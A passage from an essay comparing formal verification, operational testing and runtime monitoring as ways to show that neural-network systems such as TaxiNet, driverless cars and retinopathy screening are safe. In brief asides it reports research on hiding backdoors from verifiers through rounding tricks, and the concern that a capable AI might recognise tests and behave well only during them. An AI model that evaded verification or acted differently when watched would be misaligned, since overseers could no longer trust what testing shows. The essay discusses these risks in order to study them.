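The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. A network can add up these results for all the clauses, and the total can equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula can be true. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast, which nobody has managed in more than fifty years. The theorem is about the worst case, though, and verifiers have improved a great deal on the networks that engineers build.

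### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers have held an annual competition for verifiers since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex needed more than four days to prove the first property in the table for 41 networks.

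The competition's headline figure combines very different kinds of query, as a few of its benchmarks show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Set of inputs in each query | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within stated limits | 6 proved and 6 refuted, out of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
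| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Views from a camera that moves very slightly | 93 proved and 6 refuted, out of 100 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Pixel changes to one photograph | 0 proved and 36 refuted, out of 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes to one photograph | 18 proved, out of 18 |

The first row is probably the strongest argument for proof. Those queries include both the controller and the equations for how the controlled system moves. One of the properties is forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it. No test run can establish this, because every test run ends. But the tasks have only two to six state variables, and the networks are tiny.

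Proofs now exist for VGG16, which is more than 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. But these proofs cover far less than those for ACAS Xu, because each applies only to small changes to a single photograph. In a typical query from the indoor benchmark, the camera can move by at most a hundredth of a millimetre.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but the network usually becomes less accurate. One of the competition's benchmarks uses classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The best of them classifies 85% of the test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks routinely exceed 95%. The highest share of images that any of them provably classifies correctly is 66% when each pixel may change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps, and 35% when each may change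 by up to 8. A safety engineer therefore has to weigh the benefit of proofs against the extra mistakes on unaltered images.

### Why images are harder

The inputs to an ACAS Xu network are the same quantities an engineer would use to specify its domain. If the ODD covers aircraft between 500 and 10,000 metres away, she can put those limits straight into $X$. This doesn't work for a camera. The example car's ODD includes rain, light and speed, but its pedestrian detector receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that turns "daylight, less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour" into a set of pixel values.

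The neural network TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, there are $256^{128}$ possible images, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. A verifier could take all of them as $X$, but almost all of them look like random noise, in which no network could find the centreline. The property would fail without revealing anything about safety. The engineer needs $X$ to be the set of all images of a taxiway, and no formula describes that set.

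The usual workaround is to prove local robustness, which covers only small changes to an existing photograph. For TinyTaxiNet, *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) checks whether the network's estimates can change by more than $\varepsilon$ when no pixel changes by more than $\delta$. This check does not define the set of all taxiway images.

### Closing the loop around TaxiNet

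A single bad estimate may not matter if the next one corrects it, so for an aircraft on a taxiway the property of interest concerns the closed loop. The aircraft's position determines the image, the image determines the estimate, and the estimate determines the steering, which leads to the next position. Several teams have studied this loop using TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that follows the centreline with a camera on the right wing.

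The network estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline in metres and the heading error $\theta$ in degrees. In the version that *SAVER* (2024) describes, the aircraft is a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s, and a simple formula then sets the steering angle:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

If the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the formula gives a steering angle of $-8.1$ degrees, which turns the aircraft back towards the line. The formula and the aircraft's motion are easy to analyse, but the camera and the network are hard, and the teams dealt with them in different ways.

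Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the real network in a flight simulator. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A toolkit called VerifAI chose the starting position and surrounding conditions for each 30-second simulation. Boeing at first didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they had to find its weaknesses from its behaviour alone. They found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or even left the runway, and used these failures to retrain the network. Although the requirement was formal, the method was a guided search for failures, and even a search that finds none proves nothing about untested conditions. The method also assumes that the simulator's images resemble real ones closely enough to cause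 the same errors.

A second approach is to replace the camera with another neural network. Sydney Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generator to produce a plausible taxiway image from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error, and two numbers between $-0.8$ and $0.8$ that stand for everything else that changes the picture. Feeding the generator's output directly into the controller's network creates one larger network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle in much the same way as ACAS Xu. The verifier bounds the steering for each small range of positions and headings, across all values of the other two numbers. The equations of motion then give every position the aircraft could reach at the next step.

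The study concluded that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre for every image that the generator can produce. This gives "all images of a runway" a precise meaning, but whether it is the right meaning depends on the generator. If no setting of the two extra numbers produces a wet taxiway with a low sun, the proof doesn't cover one. The 2022 study acknowledged this and measured how well the generator covered real images. Because that measurement used a sample of photographs, applying the guarantee to real images still depends on informal evidence.

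The system also had to be simplified. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the 2022 study reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers) to greyscale images of 8 by 16 (128 numbers). It also replaced its original generator, which was too hard to analyse, with a smaller network that imitated it.

Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) analysed steering that changes continuously, and checked that the aircraft stays on the runway. It approximated the combined network with a set of linear models and a margin for error. The 2026 competition included 60 queries about whether the network stays within such margins, and nine tools answered all of them. Computation is no longer much of an obstacle for this simplified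 system, but it is still unclear how well the generator represents what a real camera would record.

A generator can leave out camera noise. *SAVER* uses random sampling to study a TaxiNet aircraft that starts 5 metres off the centreline and taxis for 100 metres, with random noise added to every pixel. It found that the aircraft could not reach a 90% likelihood of getting within 1 metre of the line. This is consistent with the 2022 proof that the aircraft stays on the runway, which is a weaker requirement. But a guarantee for clean images would not have revealed the problem.

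A third approach leaves out the images. Pasareanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, studied a 24-layer version of TaxiNet, which is much harder to verify directly. They modelled the controller and the aircraft as moving between a limited number of discrete states, and took two safety properties from their industry partner. They worked backwards from these to find the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that would keep the aircraft safe. The result applies to a network of any size whose estimates satisfy the assumption, but someone still has to show that the real network satisfies it on a real taxiway.

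A companion study from the same year, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates measured on a set of images. A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the safe region. The calculation is exact, but it assumes that the images are representative and that the chance of an error at each step depends only on the aircraft's current position.

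The second assumption can greatly change the calculated risk. Suppose the network misjudges the position in 5% of images, and five misjudgements in a row would take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. If they all come from one long shadow that stays in view for several seconds, the probability could be close to 5%. Consecutive camera images nearly always have the same lighting, so I expect real errors to come in runs.

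### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Critics of proof also object that most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds. In standard double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes out as 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ comes out as 1. The same network can therefore give different outputs on two machines that add the same terms in different orders.

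In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks in which rounding errors made a verifier miss real counterexamples, and showed how an attacker could use this to hide a backdoor. Some verifiers round carefully enough to guarantee correct bounds on a network's exact output, but the deployed network computes a rounded output, which may fall outside those bounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the deployed machine's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

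One reply is that attackers built these networks, and that ordinary training rarely produces such extreme weights. This is reasonable for a developer who trains her own network, but much less so for one who downloads it. A developer can also prove the property with a margin, for example that the speed reduction never exceeds 1.4 when the limit is 1.5. The margin must then be larger than any rounding error on the car's hardware, and establishing this requires analysing that hardware.

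The competition's organisers have run into the same difficulty. Under a new rule described by Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample must satisfy the input conditions exactly, and a fixed version of standard software calculates its output. If the output misses the property's boundary by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a rival that claimed a proof. The organisers accept that borderline cases still depend on rounding.

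Ordinary bugs may be a bigger problem in practice. In the main track, the established tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. SobolBox gave only two, although it relies on sampling and its developer says that its claims of safety are not proofs. A wrong claim of proof is hard to expose, because a rival tool has to find a counterexample. On one image benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so the scores can't show whether ACT was better or mistaken.

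The best remedy is probably for verifiers to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. The organisers name this as a long-term goal, but the competition doesn't yet require it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems generally, including ones far more capable than a taxiing controller. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the 2022 taxiing study, the image generator and the equations of motion made up the world model, and the specification was to stay on the runway. The framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability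 of harm.

Supporters think that tests become less informative as systems become more capable. A system that can recognise a test might behave well only while the test lasts, but a proof about all its outputs would hold whether or not it recognised the test. They also point out that nobody has to verify the whole AI. A large model could write a small control program together with a proof that the program is safe, and a simple checker could then reject any program whose proof fails. This would work even if the large model were opaque.

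Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and models, and that many of the most worrying threats involve parts of the world that nobody can model accurately enough. An engineer can write down how a Cessna turns, but nobody can do the same for how a new molecule will affect every human body or how a crowd will respond to a rumour. Dickson also argues that even a good model would require impractically detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

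Supporters can reply that a cautious world model doesn't have to be accurate. An engineer who doesn't know how well the tyres will grip can prove that the car is safe for every level of grip in a wide range, and have the car stop if it measures a value outside that range. This works well when the unknown is a number with plausible limits, but less well when it is something nobody thought to include. A model wide enough to allow for every possible surprise would probably allow for disasters that no controller could prevent. The disagreement is therefore largely about which tasks have a usable world model. Taxiing might have one, but giving medical advice to strangers almost certainly doesn't.

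Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines. The verification part of the agenda has progressed since 2024, though mostly on small problems. The largest network in the main track of the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. The argument that AI will reduce the work needed to produce proofs has some support. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, in two months. It gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

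World models are further behind. In *ScenicProver*, which presents a tool that combines proofs with test results, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) say that full verification of physical systems with learned components has long been intractable, partly because real surroundings are so hard to model. They add that even a small change to a component, such as retraining, can invalidate all the earlier analysis. A developer who retrains her car's pedestrian detector every month would need a new proof every month. A faster verifier would help with that, but it would not help her find out whether the generator behind the proof has ever produced a scene with a low December sun.

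## The case for testing and operating records

The proofs about a taxiing aircraft depend on how well a generator imitates its camera, whereas a test of the aircraft uses the real camera. Advocates of testing and operating records judge a system by how often it fails in the conditions it meets, and they hold that the only way to learn this is to run it there and count the failures. The count includes failures caused by things nobody modelled, such as rounding errors, a dirty lens, a mattress in the road or other drivers who behave oddly around an empty car. The person counting needs to recognise a crash but doesn't need a formula that defines "pedestrian".

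The main difficulty is that serious crashes are rare, so it takes a very long record to say much about them.

### How many miles without a failure

Suppose the example car has the same small chance $\lambda$ of a fatal failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a fatal failure is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

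To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a tester needs a record so long that a car with rate $\lambda$ would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting $e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05$ gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. With that rate as $\lambda$, the required distance is about 275 million miles without a death, according to *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A death during testing would increase the number of miles required.

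Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the rate to within 20%, and to show that a car 20% safer than human drivers really is safer. All the figures in the table assume 95% confidence, and those in the last row also assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the record has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
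| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A tester needs to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before releasing a car, developers can't show by test driving alone that it kills fewer people than human drivers do. When they wrote, Google's whole fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. But the distances in the right-hand columns are much shorter, and a large commercial fleet can now cover them.

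### Limits for flight software

Aviation engineers had already faced a more extreme version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. At that limit, it would run for about $10^{10}$ hours between failures on average. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

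They also examined whether programmers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, successive fixes reduced the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. A flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second would need a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. If the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

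Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on evidence. Suppose an assessor begins with no view about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for $t$ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another $s$ hours is

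$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be free of failures. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be as low as $10^{-9}$, $t$ has to be about $10^{10}$ hours, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

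Driving requires less reliability than aviation. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" only for rates below $10^{-7}$ per hour, and the death rate for human drivers at 25 mph is higher, at about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A big fleet can hope to measure a rate like that within a few years, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't expect to measure one of $10^{-9}$ or less.

### Starting from earlier evidence

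Lorenzo Strigini defended the RAND calculation in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He also pointed out that it assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that the accident-free miles are the only evidence. The second assumption is usually false, because by the time a car reaches the road, its makers have analysed the design, run simulations and tested the brakes.

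Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such evidence without stating more detailed beliefs than they can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, applies it to driverless cars. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior that fits them and gives the least favourable answer.

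A simple version has one belief. Before the road test, the assessor is confident to degree $\theta$ that the car's rate is no higher than some ambitious target $\varepsilon$. She wants to show that it is no higher than a looser limit $p$. In the least favourable prior, the good cars sit exactly at $\varepsilon$, where failure-free miles support them least, and the bad cars sit just above $p$, where they are most likely to get through the test by luck. After $n$ failure-free miles, her confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

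$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Let $p$ be the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ a tenth of it. An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the system's death rate is at most $\varepsilon$ needs 300 million failure-free miles to become 95% confident that it is at most $p$. She needs 159 million if she starts at 80%, and 76 million if she starts at 90%. A weak prior can make the test slightly longer than 275 million miles because the calculation uses the worst case for everything she left unstated.

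An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no test miles, so an overconfident assessor could skip the test. The method justifies a shorter test only to the extent that the earlier evidence supports the assessor's starting confidence, and nobody has a formula for turning a design review into a number such as 80%. But the method does require the assessor to write the number down, so that someone else can challenge it.

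### A trial in a narrow domain

A much shorter test is enough if the claim is modest and the domain is narrow. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that diabetes can cause, and makes a screening decision without a doctor looking at the images. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on 900 people at ten American clinics. US regulators authorised the system that year.

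The conditions were tightly controlled. Every clinic used the same model of camera. The participants were adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. If a photograph was too poor, the system prompted the operator to take another, and it gave no diagnosis if the images remained inadequate. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the system's results.

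Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The system detected 173 of them (87.4%). It also correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). The paper's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, differ because the researchers recruited extra high-risk patients and corrected for this.

With 198 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 82% to 91%. This is precise enough for a screening tool, since a person whose disease it misses can be screened again a year later. Testing the same 900 people would provide almost no information about an error that happens once in a million examinations. The trial was informative because an error rate of about one in ten was acceptable and the clinics could keep later patients and photographs similar to those in the trial.

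Results from routine care have been less uniform. *Validation of Automated Screening for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy with the IDx-DR Device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System* (van der Heijden and colleagues, 2018) compared the device with expert graders in a Dutch programme. The device detected 91% of cases under one grading scale but only 68% under another, so even a narrow trial's results depend on what the experts count as disease. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested the systems on images from more than 23,000 American veterans and found detection rates from 51% to 86%. The paper doesn't identify which system had which score, so the range is better evidence about retinopathy screening in general than about IDx-DR.

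A system can stay accurate by rejecting poor images as outside its domain, but this leaves work to other people, and a trial may understate how much. IDx-DR could grade about 96% of the trial's participants. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that a Google system used in Thai clinics rejected 21% of 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light.

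### The road record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest operating record for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes its crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
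|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The top row implies about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

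Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where its own mileage is still small, and vehicles other than passenger cars. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. For the "any injury" row, it also adjusts for crashes that people never report to the police, which make up 32% of injury crashes according to a federal study.

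That last correction raises the human figure by almost half. Without it, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower. The unit of counting can matter even more. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Since a taxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, the fair comparison is with crashed human-driven vehicles per mile. Using crashes per mile instead would make the taxis look nearly twice as bad.

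Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million of the failure-free calculation. But that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. It may not have to wait for billions, though. The 11 billion miles in the earlier table are for a car that is 20% safer than human drivers. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the national human rate, it would have an 87% chance of getting through 578 million miles with at most two deaths, which would be enough to show an improvement with 95% confidence. (A benchmark for city streets would change the exact figure.)

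The company did all of this analysis itself, although it used crash reports that federal rules require and lets others download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 736 left after removing duplicates, incidents on private property and incidents that weren't really crashes.

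Many of these were scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report. So the three researchers judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. These included 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
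|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The Austin row shows almost nothing because it is based on only two crashes. The record also includes too few crashes of some other kinds. Waymo cars collided with cyclists three times, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. In Waymo's own, much longer record, injury crashes with cyclists are 86% below the benchmark.

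The two analyses use very different benchmarks for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for the busy streets its taxis use, whereas Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports and included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Yet Waymo's injury rate is much lower than the benchmark in both analyses, by 90% in its own and 76% in the IIHS's, and I find this agreement more persuasive than either percentage.

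Some weaknesses affect both. The mileage figures come from Waymo. Almost half of the cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure, although this can't explain the fall in crashes of all kinds. The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that a rate below this average doesn't make a system "safe", and that their result may not hold for other companies or cities. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

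### Why the mix of conditions matters

An overall crash rate is a weighted average. If condition $k$ accounts for a share $w_k$ of the miles and the car crashes at rate $r_k$ in it, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

A rare condition has a small $w_k$, so even a terrible $r_k$ may barely affect $R$. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
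|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 47,500,000 | 38 | 0.8 |
| Wet road, sun high or hidden | 2,450,000 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Wet road, low sun | 50,000 | 2 | 40 |
| All | 50,000,000 | 45 | 0.9 |

This car crashes fifty times as often on a wet road under a low sun as on a dry road, though its overall average looks excellent if human drivers average 4 crashes per million miles. Suppose the company expands to a northern city where 5% of miles are wet with a low sun, 20% are wet without one and the rest are dry. The same car with the same software would crash about 3 times per million miles there, more than three times its old average.

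The tester would get little warning from the record. With two crashes in 50,000 miles, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 5 to 144 per million miles. If the car had no crashes in those miles by luck, the tester could rule out only rates above 60 per million.

Even the table is hard to draw up for a real fleet. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. This could mean that the cars are worse at night, or only that taxis do more of their driving then. Teoh and colleagues couldn't tell which, because nobody had mileage broken down by lighting conditions. The effect of the mix of cities is easy to check. Weighting the human rates for the four areas by Waymo's miles instead of human drivers' miles lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84, and reduces Waymo's advantage only from 68% to 67%.

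A developer who tests before release has to choose the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock (2026) illustrates this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both did their work correctly, but neither measured the 90.7% that a customer in Germany should expect, given that the country has about four cats for every three dogs.

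The same objection applies to pairwise coverage. A pairwise test set can find faults, but a network's pass rate on it doesn't estimate how often the network will succeed in service, because the set doesn't reflect how common each combination is.

Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the written ODD. The developer starts with a structured description of everything in the domain, much like the ISO tree of attributes, and states how common each value is, such as rain in 20% of operating hours. Describing how attributes depend on one another is harder. If the state of the road surface depends on five other attributes with five values each, a full table of conditional probabilities has 3,125 rows, and adding a value to any attribute means revising the table. The developer instead writes the dependency as a function, for example one that makes ice more likely as the temperature falls. An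 algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both the functions and the stated frequencies.

She can draw representative tests from this model and calculate how many the system must pass before testing can stop. She can also reweight old test results for a new mix of conditions, or check whether the training data are balanced. The report demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation, where the surroundings are simpler than on a city street.

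The weak point is probably the dependencies between conditions. Suppose the road is wet in 20% of hours and the sun is low in 10%. Given only those figures, the two could coincide in anywhere from 0% to 10% of hours, or in 2% if they are independent. The model therefore depends most on the tester's judgement for the combination that worries her most. Representative sampling also yields few tests of rare conditions, since a condition with a 0.1% share gets about 10 of 10,000 tests. She can test such a condition more heavily and give those results less weight in the average, but she has to know which condition to choose.

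### What statistical guarantees cover

Some methods provide a mathematical guarantee for a learned component without using information about its internal workings. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer.

Suppose the example car has a network that labels objects as cars, cyclists, pedestrians and so on, with a probability for each label. The developer takes 999 labelled images that she did not use for training. She scores each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means the network gave the correct label little probability. She sorts the scores and calls the 900th smallest $q$. For a new image, the method outputs every label whose score is at most $q$. A clear picture might produce only "cyclist",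 and a blurred one "cyclist or pedestrian".

The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The guarantee holds for any network, although a bad one will often list nearly every label.

The 90% is an average over all images, however, so the sets could be right 91% of the time in ordinary light but only 10% of the time under a low sun, if low sun is rare enough. The developer can calibrate separately for each condition, but only for conditions she has listed and photographed. The guarantee also covers only the labels, not whether the car brakes in time.

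Learning theory offers bounds on a network's error rate. If a developer tests a finished network on $n$ independent images that played no part in training, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. If she uses the training images instead, the bound has to account for training having picked the network because it did well on them. The simplest way is to count the $M$ networks that training could have produced and add $\ln M$ to the numerator. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. Even with a million training images, the upper bound on the error is then about 330%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

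Newer bounds are much tighter. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy proved an error of at most about 16% for a network that sorts handwritten digits into two groups. Its measured error was about 3%. A held-out test set still gives a more useful number for a safety claim.

Conformal prediction and these bounds all assume that the test images and the images in service come from the same source, and only informal evidence can show whether they do. A developer who calibrates in summer has no guarantee in December. If she knows exactly how the mix of conditions has changed, she can reweight the calibration images to match, but reweighting can't help with conditions that none of them show. Images from a moving car also arrive in long, similar runs, so 10,000 frames from one afternoon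 provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent photographs.

### When the software changes

Fleet operators change their software often, sometimes to correct a fault that led to a recall. Strictly, each release is a new system, and the statistical argument covers only the version that drove the miles. A critic could therefore object that software no longer in use drove most of Waymo's 271 million miles.

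Waymo replies that splitting the record by release would leave too few miles in each part to draw conclusions. Its mileage has also grown so fast that recent software accounts for most of the total. Researchers who study automatic emergency braking routinely pool several manufacturers' versions to measure the technology's effect. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, using tests and a safety case before the software is released. The road record then serves as a check on whether that process works.

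This is a fair defence of using the pooled figure to measure what the programme has achieved so far. It supports predictions about the next release less well, because the past record applies to that release only if the process that approved it is as good as before.

A large fleet can also test a new release quickly, at least for common kinds of harm. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week. If a new version drives five million miles in a week, it should have about 3 injury crashes at the current rate, compared with 19 at the human rate. A release that had become as dangerous as the average driver would therefore be detectable within days. Serious crashes are too rare for such a quick check. Even at the human rate, the fleet would have only about one in that week, with about a one in three chance of none. A fault that occurs only in low sun on wet roads could take far longer to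 detect.

Conservative Bayesian inference offers a way to carry over part of an old version's operating record to its replacement. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020), Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao let the assessor state how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old, and then assume the worst about everything else. Her confidence has to come from knowing what the update changed. An engineer who edits one line of a braking rule can usually say which situations the edit affects, but this is much harder after retraining a network, because every parameter may have changed.

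## The case for monitoring the boundary during operation

Proofs and operating records can miss a fault that appears only when the sun is low. Advocates of monitoring conclude that nobody can fully check the domain or the network in advance. They accept that the learned component will sometimes be wrong, and add a simpler part that detects trouble and takes over. Engineers can then focus their proofs and tests on that part.

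A monitor can check how the system is behaving, whether current conditions are within the written ODD, or whether the inputs resemble the training data. Each check misses some dangers that the others might catch.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

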